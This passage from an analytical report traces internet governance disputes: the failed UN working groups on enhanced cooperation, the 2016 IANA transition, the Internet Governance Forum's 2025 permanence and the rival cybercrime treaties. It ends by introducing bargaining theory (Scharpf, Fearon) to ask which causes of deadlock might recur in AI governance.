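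Fonseca, a Brazilian ambassador, asked members what the main characteristics of enhanced cooperation were and what the group should recommend, and he received 37 contributions. The first question was easy to answer. CSTD's *Draft Report of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), which Fonseca circulated three weeks before the last meeting, lists seven characteristics, including transparency, inclusiveness and "responsiveness to innovation". Hardly anyone could object to these, whatever they thought of a new body.

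Governments had the most trouble agreeing on institutions. The draft proposed an annual General Assembly debate on enhanced cooperation. It also included three more modest ideas in square brackets: a permanent working group under the commission, a permanent mechanism meeting alongside the IGF, and a facility inside the IGF to supply governments with information. None of these proposals survived. The United States objected, for example, that the Assembly had already assigned the review of WSIS to the commission.

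The group could not agree on a new body, so members had to decide how to record that some of them had asked for one. Fonseca's draft put every proposal in an annex, with a note that proposals without consensus "do not have the same status" as the recommendations. He also suggested a box summarising the arguments for and against a new institution. Parminder Jeet Singh, of the Indian campaign group IT for Change, was willing to accept the box, but others rejected it.

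The group spent its final day, 31 January 2018, on this problem, as the transcript, UNCTAD's *Fifth Meeting Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), records. In the afternoon Fonseca offered a new draft, with a section on "key issues" that described the disagreement about institutions, followed by eleven recommendations he believed everybody could accept. Singh replied that nobody reads the list of disagreements in a UN report. "People go to recommendations", he said, and these would become the official definition of enhanced cooperation. He singled out the third, on avoiding duplication and improving "existing international fora". Fonseca immediately offered to delete "existing".

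Cuba asked for ten deletions, including the heading "recommendations", and wanted the text to say that the group had "discussed" the list rather than recommended it. The US delegate replied that there would then be no report, because the General Assembly had asked for recommendations. Mexico was astonished because it thought the recommendations had been agreed. Fonseca acknowledged that they had been at one point, but said the objectors' consent had always depended on the rest of the package.

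During a break in the evening, Britain and Cuba worked out a trade. The group would drop the section on disagreements, which Britain wanted removed, and add a twelfth recommendation to keep considering enhanced cooperation, "including the possibility of new institutional approaches". Cuba asked to add "within the U.N. system". The business representative could not accept the new wording. Russia wanted to remove six of the recommendations and keep the section on disagreements, because without it readers would not understand what the group had argued about.

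Later drafts moved further from agreement. Russia proposed recommending wider use of intergovernmental bodies, and Britain countered with a sentence from the Tunis Agenda about the "facilitating role" of such bodies. The British text also left out the "new institutional approaches", an omission Cuba called "totally unacceptable". Russia then asked that "respective roles and responsibilities" follow every mention of stakeholders, of which the British delegate counted nine. A German delegate reported that even in the Tunis Agenda "stakeholders" appeared 38 times and "roles and responsibilities" only five. Soon after half past midnight, Fonseca said he saw no way to bridge the gap.

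Shamika Sirimanne, speaking for the commission's secretariat, wondered aloud whether taxpayers should pay for any more of this.

### Why the talks kept failing

Both chairs officially blamed "the complexity and political sensitivity of the topic" for the lack of recommendations, Major in 2014 and Fonseca in CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018). Fonseca added that members still disagreed about the nature, objectives and scope of the process. He had been blunter in the meetings: "For some enhanced cooperation is a tool; for some it is a mechanism." A concession from one side therefore did not look like one to the other. Canada's delegate saw "no overlapping space" between the two ideas and thought five or six more working groups might not help.

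That points to the undefined mandate as a cause. The General Assembly told both groups to work from the Tunis Agenda, which had not defined enhanced cooperation. Without a definition, there was no test of success, so the United States could maintain that enhanced cooperation was happening while Saudi Arabia maintained that nobody had implemented it. But the vagueness was partly a result of the dispute, because governments already disagreed at Tunis and could not have written an exact mandate without first agreeing.

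The consensus rules were a separate obstacle. Hill complained that the first group never analysed why problems such as spam or the high cost of access in poor countries had gone unsolved, because some members would not agree that existing bodies were failing to solve them. The rule was meant for the group's conclusions, but it also prevented this analysis. In the second group, it allowed a few objectors to block a list that most speakers supported.

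Voting would probably not have saved the process, though. At Dubai the majority won, but the United States and most of its allies refused to sign the resulting treaty. When the minority controls much of what the majority wants to govern, a vote ends the deadlock but splits the participants.

Finally, neither side lost much by ending without a report. Hill (2018), in *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues*, argued that "no report" was both camps' best alternative to a deal. Defenders of the existing arrangements did not want a report that mentioned new institutions. Reformers did not want one that left them out, since that would imply that none were needed. Hill was a reformer in the group himself, but the transcript largely supports his account. The US delegate said that having no report would not be "the end of the world". Singh expected to be having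 the same argument in ten years.

Of the three causes, governments' willingness to go without an agreement probably explains the most. Governments at Tunis also worked by consensus and wrote vaguely, but they still created the IGF because by the end nearly everybody preferred a forum to nothing, and nobody felt that way about any text on enhanced cooperation. Governments may not have been content with that outcome, since people stayed until after midnight and Britain and Cuba both moved a long way. Lea Kaspar, of the campaign group Global Partners Digital, fairly asked Singh how having no report would help if he wanted to keep the conversation going.

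### Was it happening anyway?

The US delegate's larger claim was that "however you define it, it is happening". The ITU had described this view in 2013, along with the opposite view that the process was still in its preliminary stages. The claim has considerable merit, since governments by then had far more places to discuss the internet than in 2005 and had acknowledged progress in the 2015 review. Some members of the first group also feared that more intergovernmental control would stifle innovation or free expression. Marilyn Cade, a business member who had been involved in the talks since WSIS, reminded her colleagues that the Secretary-General already reported on the subject.

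Hill answered that by 2018 the gap in access between rich and poor countries and the spam problem were both worse than in 2003, and security and privacy had become major problems. He also accused defenders of the existing system of inconsistency, because they opposed a new UN body and insisted on open, inclusive talks while taking internet questions to the World Trade Organization and to private trade negotiations, which were neither open nor inclusive.

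The charge of inconsistency is the better of Hill's two arguments. Spam might have grown just as fast under a UN committee, and he offers no evidence that a new body would have reduced it. On the other side, more cooperation is not the same as equal cooperation. BTW Media points out that an organisation can open its meetings without giving any government more influence over its decisions, and that nobody agreed how to measure the difference.

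The General Assembly returned to the subject in December 2025, in its twenty-year review of WSIS. Governments made the IGF permanent but, according to BTW Media, only reaffirmed their commitment to enhanced cooperation. They did not create an institution for it or adopt the recommendations that the second working group had failed to agree on. A government that thinks an organisation has denied it an equal footing still has no designated place to complain.

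## How did the United States give up its oversight of the domain name system?

While governments argued about what "enhanced cooperation" meant, the US government gave up its oversight of the domain name system, which had started the dispute. It announced its intention in March 2014 and let its contract with ICANN lapse at the end of September 2016. This required no treaty, and the governments that had argued over the subject at Tunis never voted on it.

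### What the US government held

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), the US government had no statutory authority over the domain name system and worked through agreements instead. By 2009, its general oversight of ICANN had shrunk to a voluntary agreement that either side could leave at any time. Under a separate and more important contract, ICANN carried out the IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) functions, which were distributing IP addresses, keeping the registers of codes that internet standards use, and processing changes to the root zone.

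Each of those changes needed NTIA's approval, but this was routine. NTIA (2014) explained that an official checked that ICANN's automated email had come by a secure route, listed the standard details and included ICANN's certification that it had followed its procedures. Officials did not judge the content. In November 2014 they received 47 requests to alter the root zone, 30 to update a database of contact details, and 22 to create a top-level domain or move one to a new operator. They answered every request within a day. They had the authority to refuse requests but never did.

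That clean record is only partly reassuring, because the government could pressure ICANN before any request arrived. In June 2005 ICANN gave preliminary approval to .xxx, a domain for pornography. NTIA officials at first told conservative campaigners that they had no say over the substance of domain names. The campaigners persisted, thousands of emails arrived, and on 11 August the head of NTIA wrote to ICANN asking for a delay. CBS News reported that his letter had "particular resonance" because his agency could veto ICANN's decisions.

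Mueller's research group later reviewed 88 pages of internal correspondence that the applicant had obtained. The Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006) found that NTIA officials had also telephoned other governments' representatives and urged them to object. ICANN and the US government publicly attributed the delay to a letter from the chairman of ICANN's governmental committee, but he wrote it after NTIA had sent him its own letter. ICANN rejected the application in May 2006 and did not approve the domain until 2011.

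The head of NTIA wrote to ICANN only six weeks after the United States had presented its control of the list as a guarantee of stability, while governments were preparing for the Tunis summit. The Internet Governance Project opposed oversight by any single government, and officials had blacked out so much of the correspondence that nobody could tell who had ordered the change of policy. Still, the dates of the letters support the project's main argument that a national overseer is open to domestic political pressure.

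NTIA could also set terms whenever the contract came up for renewal. In 2011 it added new requirements, including a conflict-of-interest policy and a separation between the people who make policy and those who carry it out. It then cancelled the tender, saying that no bid met the requirements. ICANN eventually kept the work, but it had learned that it could lose the contract. Supporters of the American role valued this threat as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt or fell under the control of one faction.

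### From Dubai to Montevideo

Mueller dates the change in the US position to the Dubai conference of December 2012. Other governments there kept pointing out that the United States advocated private, multistakeholder governance while holding a power over ICANN that no other state had. He told Hendrix that the administration "somehow" became convinced that it should resolve this contradiction by keeping its original promise and giving up that power.

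In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how much of the world's communications the agency collected. The root zone had nothing to do with this surveillance. Mueller acknowledges this, but he thinks it was "not entirely unfair" to link the two politically. The case for American oversight had always depended on other countries trusting the United States.

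On 7 October 2013 the heads of ten organisations that coordinate the internet's technical infrastructure met in Uruguay. The organisations included the IETF, the Internet Architecture Board, the five regional registries that hand out IP addresses, and ICANN. The W3C's *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013) expressed the leaders' strong concern about surveillance and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". The leaders wanted all stakeholders, including all governments, to take part on an equal footing, which the Tunis Agenda had reserved for governments.

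The United States had long defended its role by calling it a service to the engineers and companies that ran the network. Now the engineers wanted that role to end, and so, in effect, did ICANN, the contractor. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, that autumn, and they announced an international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo the following April.

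### The offer of March 2014

The US government moved before the meeting could press it to. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to "the global multistakeholder community" and asked ICANN to convene everyone concerned to write a plan. The plan needed broad support, and it had to:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model
- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the domain name system
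- meet the needs of the customers of the IANA functions
- keep the internet open

NTIA also said it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement, citing resolutions passed by both houses of Congress. The contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015. CircleID (2014) reported that even the head of the ITU, which had once hoped to take over much of ICANN's work, welcomed the announcement.

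Apart from the ban on government control, the conditions were about as vague as the Tunis Agenda. Nobody can measure whether a plan "enhances" the multistakeholder model, and in 2015 GAO found that NTIA still had no formal method for judging a plan. But NTIA alone would decide whether a plan met the conditions, and nobody had ever held that power over enhanced cooperation.

### São Paulo

The Brazilian meeting, NETmundial, took place on 23 and 24 April. Its chairman, Virgilio Almeida, told the closing session that more than 900 people had attended, 19 per cent of them from governments, 20 per cent from business and 23 per cent from civil society (NETmundial, 2014). With remote participants, the total was about 1,480 people from 97 countries, according to RIPE NCC's *NETmundial Concludes With Multistakeholder Statement*. Speakers from different groups queued in separate lines that took turns,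 so ministers had to wait like other speakers.

The participants at NETmundial wrote a non-binding statement in two days. They welcomed the American announcement, asked that the discussion extend "beyond the ICANN community" and hoped the transition would be finished by September 2015. They also declared that mass surveillance undermines trust in the internet.

Almeida proposed that the room adopt the text by acclamation. It did so with a standing ovation, and he gave the floor to Russia, India and Cuba only afterwards. Russia complained that a committee had chosen among the comments by criteria nobody could discover, and said it would not implement the result. India had wanted a chairman's summary and had no mandate to accept many of the recommendations. Cuba thought the discussion belonged in the United Nations. A spokesman for several civil society groups was also disappointed, because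 the statement did not endorse net neutrality (the principle that networks treat all traffic alike) or condemn surveillance strongly enough.

Any of the three governments could have stopped the text in a UN working group, but here they could only dissent from it. The drawback was that the host had a great deal of discretion. APC, a network of civil society groups, criticised the lack of defined procedures and the impromptu decisions about drafting.

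The Internet Governance Project read the outcome as a repudiation of the Tunis Agenda. This reading has some merit, since participants agreed to interpret the "respective roles and responsibilities" of stakeholders flexibly, and governments had used that phrase for a decade to limit the role of others. But participants also listed the meaning of "equal footing" as a matter for further discussion, and the Tunis Agenda had left that question open too.

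### Writing the plan

ICANN ran two parallel processes, one on the IANA functions and the other on its own accountability. NTIA would not give up its oversight until both were finished. For the IANA functions, a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities asked the users of each function to write their own part of the plan, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

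The regional address registries and the IETF finished their transition proposals by January 2015. They already supervised their parts of the work from outside ICANN, so they could carry on much as before. The domain name community had a harder problem, because ICANN both made domain name policy and processed the resulting changes, and nobody would oversee it once NTIA left. The community's working group, with 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, argued over whether to create an outside body to hold the contract or to trust ICANN with it. The group missed its deadline and delivered a compromise in June. ICANN would hold the contract, but a new, legally separate subsidiary called Post-Transition IANA would do the work. A committee of customers would monitor the subsidiary, and periodic reviews could lead to the work being taken away from ICANN.

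The group agreed to this only on condition that ICANN first became more accountable, as the coordination group noted in ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*. This was the sorest point. ICANN had abolished its board elections years before, and the threat of losing the contract was one of the few outside checks on its directors. The accountability group therefore designed a replacement for the threat, called the Empowered Community. Through it, ICANN's constituent groups jointly hold the sole legal power to appoint directors. After a set sequence of petition and consultation, they can:

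- reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws
- remove one director or the whole board
- inspect ICANN's books
- start a binding independent review of a decision

The drafters checked the design against 37 possible disasters, such as insolvency, a lawsuit, or the capture of ICANN by a single group. The changes in the end came to this:

| Task | Before October 2016 | Afterwards |
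|---|---|---|
| Approving root zone changes | NTIA | No separate approval; the operator instructs Verisign |
| Running the domain name functions | ICANN, under contract to NTIA | Post-Transition IANA, under contract to ICANN |
| Distributing IP addresses | ICANN, under contract to NTIA | ICANN, under contract to the five regional registries |
| Disciplining ICANN's board as a last resort | NTIA, by threatening to move the contract | The Empowered Community, by removing directors |

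ICANN and Verisign ran the new root zone procedure in parallel with the old one for 90 days without trouble. ICANN's board accepted the plan in March 2016, and in June NTIA found that it met the conditions.

### Congress and the courts

The opposition came mostly from Republicans in Washington. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies said that the Obama administration was giving the internet to Russia and China. Others accepted the idea but distrusted the timetable. Two writers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed extending the contract for two years, so that ICANN could work under its new rules while the government could still step back in. That was a reasonable suggestion, since nobody could undo the handover later. NTIA replied in its *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) that an extension could not usefully test last-resort powers that everyone hoped never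 to need. Supporters also feared that a delay would convince other governments that the United States had never been serious about the handover.

Congress had leverage through NTIA's budget, and in the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years it barred the agency from spending money on giving up its role. NTIA extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. Congress had specified that the second ban would not apply in the 2017 fiscal year, which began on 1 October, so opponents needed a new law before that date. The House Appropriations Committee approved another ban and Cruz introduced a bill, but neither became law in time.

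NTIA's published conditions helped by giving House members who were uneasy about the handover a version of it they could vote for. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have let the transition go ahead once NTIA certified that the plan met those conditions and Congress had had 30 legislative days to review it. The Senate did not pass the bill.

Some opponents argued that the root zone was government property, which only Congress may give away. GAO thought the root zone was unlikely to be government property. The government did own some related property, but it would keep all of it except possibly its contractual right to have its contractors finish their work. It would give up that right only if NTIA terminated the agreements early instead of letting them expire, and GAO found that NTIA had the authority to do that.

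On 29 September the attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued in federal court in Texas, claiming that ending US oversight of ICANN threatened free speech and the government's .gov and .mil domains. Judge George Hanks ruled against them the next day. Murphy (2016) reported in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* that Hanks called their fears speculation and noted that any harm ICANN had already done them had occurred under the oversight they wanted to keep. The government's contract with ICANN expired that night. The states dropped the case two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016).

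### Why this dispute ended

The US oversight role was narrow. Ending it required one operational change, the removal of a check that had never stopped anything, and ICANN and Verisign could test this beforehand. An operator was already doing the work, so nobody had to design a new institution or agree on where to put it. The deadline slipped by a year, but it kept people negotiating because each party knew the contract would expire unless someone decided to extend it.

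Meanwhile, keeping control had become a political problem. NTIA described its role as a long-standing "source of irritation to foreign governments" and predicted that calls for UN control would grow louder if it stayed. NTIA was defending its own policy, and some critics concluded from the Snowden affair that foreign governments were now more dangerous and the United States should keep control. But American companies evidently agreed with NTIA, since a clerical power that the government could hardly use in public mattered little to them. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft signed a letter in support, as did the US Chamber of Commerce.

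I would not call the result an agreement between the two sides of Tunis, however.

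## What did twenty years of non-binding discussion achieve?

The end of American oversight removed the oldest grievance, but it did not change either side's view of who should govern the internet. The two sides at Tunis still shared the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Critics on both sides treat it as the consolation prize of a failed negotiation. Iran complained in December 2025 that governments were using the forum as a substitute for the enhanced cooperation they had promised. In June 2025, the Internet Governance Project, which wants less government control, had called for an end to the whole WSIS process after "20 years of repetitive meetings and outcome documents".

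### How the forum works

The UN Secretary-General convenes the forum and appoints an advisory group of 40 people from governments, business, civil society and the technical and academic communities. A third of its members change each year. The group plans the annual meeting, which usually lasts a week, from proposals that anyone may submit. Attendance is free. A Leadership Panel, added in 2022, is supposed to carry the forum's ideas to bodies that can act on them. Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, chaired it in 2025.

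Much of the Internet Governance Forum's work happens between its annual meetings. By its own account, it had 32 active "dynamic coalitions" in February 2026, which are self-organised groups that each follow one subject for years, such as child safety online or access for people with disabilities. Other groups collect good practice on problems like spam, or study newer subjects, including AI. More than 178 national, regional and youth forums also run independently on the same principles. Since 2017 each annual meeting has ended with "messages" that summarise the main points, but the forum adopts no resolutions.

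The 2025 meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, was one of the largest. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) counts 3,435 people on site and more than 6,000 online, at 262 sessions. Governments made up 35 per cent of participants, civil society 34 per cent and business 14 per cent. That balance depends heavily on the host. At Riyadh in 2024, governments made up 48 per cent and civil society only 11 per cent. Africans were 44 per cent of participants in Addis Ababa in 2022 but 10 per cent in Norway, where over 70 per cent came from highly developed countries. Anyone may attend, but travel costs strongly affect who does.

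The forum costs little by the standards of international institutions. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) shows that its trust fund spent $1.9 million in 2025, including $1.17 million on staff and $377,000 on travel. That comes to about $200 per participant, not counting the conference itself, which the host government pays for. Nearly all the income, $2.5 million, came from voluntary donations by governments, companies and technical organisations. The fund ended the year with more than $3 million in hand, so its dependence on donors who could stop giving was a bigger problem than a shortage of money.

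### What can it take credit for?

The most concrete claims concern internet exchange points, where local networks hand traffic directly to one another instead of sending it abroad and back. The number in Africa more than doubled in a decade. InternetNZ's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, a summary of a report by ICANN and the Internet Society, adds that delays in Kenya and Nigeria fell from 600 milliseconds to 10, and attributes the growth to ideas shared at the forum's sessions. Participants in a 2025 session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Main Session 3*, also credited the forum with undersea cables, Brazil's law on internet rights and the handover of the IANA functions.

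These claims should be discounted somewhat. The Internet Society helps pay for the forum, and both it and ICANN wanted governments to renew the forum that year. Local operators had to build and run the exchange points, and nobody has shown how many they would have built without the forum. The handover depended on decisions in Washington and on two years of drafting through ICANN. Years of discussion may well have helped the drafters understand one another, but that is a much smaller claim. ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025) acknowledges that the forum's impact is "difficult to trace" because other people carry out its ideas elsewhere.

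Critics have long complained that the forum decides nothing. It has no power to decide, but governments at Tunis did allow it to make recommendations, and it has generally published summaries instead. Its supporters see this weakness too. In April 2026 the UN department that houses the forum's secretariat brought together experts to discuss its future. UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) records that they asked for "more actionable and policy-relevant outputs" but wanted the forum to stay out of negotiation. They suggested, among other things, a one-year trial of "policy labs", small groups that would produce short, practical papers on new problems. They also asked for indicators of the forum's effectiveness, so after twenty years its supporters still had no agreed way to tell whether it worked.

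The forum has nevertheless outlived its rivals. The Digital Solidarity Fund, which the summit intended to pay for connecting poor countries, closed in 2009. The proposed council of governments was never created. Governments renewed the forum in 2010 and 2015, when they could have let it lapse. That is evidence that they valued it, though perhaps only as an inexpensive meeting that threatened nobody.

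### Consensus without agreement

The Internet Governance Forum's second renewal ran out in 2025, and the UN General Assembly considered its future in the twenty-year review of WSIS. Nobody opposed making the forum permanent. The argument was over money and, once again, the role of governments.

CircleID's *WSIS+20* gives a draft-by-draft account of the talks. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, who led them, spent six months consulting everyone concerned. But when the final negotiations opened at the UN on 9 December, only governments could attend. Even an advisory board that the two ambassadors had set up to speak for other participants could not observe. Within two days, most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets. The ambassadors then circulated a new draft under a "silence procedure", by which a text stands unless somebody objects before a deadline. Several governments objected to a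 total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document.

Another draft failed over the weekend. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, then worked out a final version overnight, and delegates received it on the morning the high-level meeting began. The US government had hinted that it would demand a vote, and a group of leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the forum. The United States kept quiet until the last afternoon, when it announced that it had reservations but would not call a vote. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December.

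The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173, made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations" with a stable secretariat. Paragraph 101 was harder to negotiate. Some developing countries, with Russia, had wanted a separate track in which only governments would negotiate recommendations. The forum's supporters saw this as an indirect way to introduce enhanced cooperation. Under the compromise, the forum is to work on "establishing and facilitating a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Both supporters and opponents of a separate track can read this wording in their favor, because it provides for a dialogue among governments but includes all stakeholders.

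It is unclear whether the "Government Dialogue" creates anything new. The experts who met in April suggested that it could be adapted from the ministerial sessions that host countries already organise. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) left open whether the dialogue would go beyond the forum's existing track for members of parliament.

Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) transcribes the speeches around the adoption, which show how little the consensus covered. The United States dissociated itself from any language contrary to its stated positions, and others did the same for particular paragraphs or recorded reservations.

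| Delegation | Complaint about who governs | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The text lends legitimacy to international governance of the internet | References to the UN's AI panel, disinformation, gender and climate; criticism of sanctions |
| Group of 77 (developing countries) and China | Negotiators weakened the dialogue among governments | Too little on finance; no statement that rich countries bear greater responsibilities |
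| Iran | Enhanced cooperation remains undefined and unimplemented | The human rights section |
| India | The text should have been clearer about the primary role of states | Too little on finance and technology transfer |
| Russia | None in this session | Language on "information integrity"; a digital role for the UN human rights office |
| Argentina | Opposes governance that limits sovereignty | Gender, disinformation and the UN's development goals |

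Saudi Arabia and Nigeria had reservations about wording on sexual violence and reproductive health, Israel about a phrase on foreign occupation, and Ukraine about the paragraph against sanctions. Several delegations also complained that the last stage of the talks had been opaque. The United States and Iran objected, for opposite reasons, to how the text treated authority over the internet, and their positions were roughly the same as in 2005.

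The United States still praised the multistakeholder approach, but it now objected to much of the UN's other digital work, including the AI fellowships for government officials, which it called more bureaucracy. In April it had already voted against a resolution preparing the review. The forum's supporters, who had counted on Washington for two decades, had to lobby it in December.

### A victory or a takeover?

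The Internet Society welcomed the decision, which one of its directors called "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025). Now that the forum no longer has to seek renewal every ten years, it can plan ahead and look for steadier funding.

The Internet Governance Project saw the same decision as the UN absorbing the forum. It had hoped that ending WSIS would free the IGF to become an independent institution, like ICANN. Instead, the forum is now an official function of the UN bureaucracy, and its staffing follows UN budget procedures. The project wondered whether the forum would infect the multilateral system with a "multistakeholder virus" or whether absorption would make internet governance more multilateral. It was fairly relaxed about the new dialogue among governments, provided they then discuss their positions with everybody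 else. It was more annoyed that the resolution does not formally recognize the 2016 handover.

The takeover is a smaller change than it sounds. The Secretary-General has convened the forum from the beginning, and the same UN department already managed its money. The takeover does add a claim on the UN's regular budget, which governments alone decide. The UN secretariat told the Assembly that the department would need about $1.27 million, including six posts, subject to cash being available. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the Assembly cut staff posts by almost 19 per cent in the same month. By April the experts expected only partial support, with donations still paying for most staff and activities.

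The forum's first meeting as a permanent body is due to open in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. In CircleID's *The First Casualty*, Muhammad Shabbir fears that cuts will fall first on captions and sign-language interpretation. The UN's Geneva office tried to withdraw both from human rights meetings earlier in the year, but restored them after protests. Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen raised a larger problem that July in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, arguing that permanence was "only the beginning" and that the forum now had to show it was relevant. They may be right, but a permanent mandate also removes the deadline that used to make people ask whether the forum was relevant.

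### Binding rules, made elsewhere

Governments already had one binding treaty on the internet before they met in Tunis, so the deadlock did not extend to the whole subject. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001 and came into force in 2004. The Tunis Agenda mentions it as an example of an existing framework.

The convention requires its members to criminalize acts such as computer fraud, breaking into computers and interfering with data. Their police must be able to order a company to preserve data before it disappears, and members must help with one another's investigations. European officials wrote it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. About 80 states have since joined, many outside Europe. Russia refused, chiefly because one clause lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country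 without asking that country's government. India objected that it had no part in the drafting.

Russia therefore proposed a UN treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union opposed the negotiations but then took part in them. The negotiating committee could adopt provisions by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so staying away would have left others to write a treaty that American and European companies might have to deal with abroad. In the final session, in August 2024, Iran forced a vote on deleting a clause that protects human rights and lost 102 to 23. The committee then approved the whole text by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote that December.

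The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. About 70 states, including Russia, China and Britain, signed it there, as did the European Union, but the United States did not. The treaty takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, so for now the Budapest Convention is the better evidence that governments can bind themselves.

These talks ended in a treaty, while the talks on enhanced cooperation could not produce a single agreed recommendation, partly because crime was a better-defined subject. Delegates argued bitterly about which crimes to include, but they knew what a treaty on crime looks like and could borrow articles from Budapest and from earlier UN conventions on corruption and organised crime. The working groups on enhanced cooperation had no definition of the term to borrow. It was also clear who would decide on the treaty. Companies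 and campaigners could attend and comment, but only governments make criminal law, and few people dispute that they should. The members of the working groups on enhanced cooperation were still arguing about who should decide, and had to settle that before they could settle anything else.

The possibility of a vote also mattered, because it gave each camp a reason not to walk away. Voting is not enough by itself, as was clear after the 2012 Dubai conference. But the two-thirds rule set a higher threshold, which gave each camp a reason to seek votes from states in neither camp.

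Leaving the decision to governments produced a UN treaty that Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an American digital rights group) and a number of large technology companies opposed. Their main objection is that its powers reach well beyond cybercrime. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one that carries at least four years in prison, and in some countries that includes criticism of the government or gay sex. Most of the safeguards depend on each country's own law. The critics also fear for journalists and security researchers, because the treaty lets states prosecute people for accessing a computer without permission without having to prove dishonest intent.

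Defenders of the treaty point to the clause that Iran tried and failed to delete, which says that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. A government may also refuse a request that it believes is meant to persecute someone for their politics or religion. Those protections are real, but the second does nothing for a dissident whose host government is willing to comply. A forum where campaigners speak on equal terms might have produced a better text, though it would more probably have produced none.

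The deadlock that began at WSIS was over who should govern the internet, and it did not extend to every rule about what people may do there. A cybercrime treaty leaves each government in charge of its own police and courts and gives nobody authority over the root zone or ICANN, so a government can accept its duties without accepting a superior. But because of the old dispute, governments that agreed hacking should be a crime could not agree on who should write the treaty, and there are now two. Europe and its allies wrote one in a regional organisation of their own, and Russia started the other in the UN, where every state has a vote.

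## Which causes of deadlock should recur with AI, and where does the comparison fail?

The likely causes of the internet deadlock, from American control of the root zone to the consensus rules, were all present in 2005, so we cannot tell from the history alone how much each one mattered. Judging that requires a theory of how governments reach agreements, and three political scientists had developed most of one before WSIS began.

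### What a consensus rule lets through

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) asked why the European Community neither progressed nor fell apart. He had seen the same pattern in West Germany, where the federal government and the states ran some programmes jointly. In both systems, member governments took part directly in central decisions, which required unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement. When governments bargained out of self-interest, an agreement had to leave each of them at least as well off as it would be without cooperation.

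A body that works by consensus adopts an option only if every party likes it at least as much as what that party would get without a deal. The total benefit to all the parties makes no difference.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Three parties are negotiating over a technology: a dominant state that already controls it, a rival state, and a bloc of other countries. Each number is how much better or worse off a party would be with a deal than without one.

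| Option | Dominant state | Rival state | Bloc of others | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Discussion forum | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Binding council | -2 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Binding council, after concessions | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

The binding council is worth more in total than the forum (4 against 3), but the dominant state would lose from it and can refuse. The rival and the bloc settle for the forum because it is better than nothing, as reformers did at Tunis.

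The council could become acceptable in two ways. If keeping control became so burdensome that the dominant state's no-deal outcome fell to -3, it would lose less with the council, at -2. It would still prefer the forum, so the council would be possible but not certain. Or the rival and the bloc could each concede 1.5 to the dominant state, perhaps by accepting limits on the council's powers. The council would then give (1, 1.5, 1.5), which is at least as good as the forum for everyone.

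The no-deal outcome can also change during the talks. Scharpf pointed out that once governments have a joint arrangement, failing to agree leaves it in place. In the example, once the forum exists, the dominant state compares the council with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so the total concessions needed to win its consent rise from 2 to 3. Reformers who accept a forum as a first step may therefore make the second step harder to achieve.

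This is close to what he meant by a trap: a joint arrangement produces worse results than a single government could, but nobody with the power to change it would gain from changing it gradually. The Community made even makeshift changes in 1984 only because Britain threatened to leave and the farm policy was nearly bankrupt.

Scharpf's joint-decision trap only partly fits the Tunis talks. Concessions can't always make up for a loss, and one of his examples is a loss of national sovereignty, which was a large part of the argument over the internet. He also excluded bodies that members can easily leave, and the United States could easily have walked out of the UN talks. The consensus rule therefore explains the lack of a council better than the trap does.

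### Why governments hold out

The table contains only one kind of council, but real negotiators can choose among many and disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments must therefore first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it.

Fearon agreed with earlier theorists that states can enforce agreements more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. But he showed that this expectation can also make bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will last for decades.

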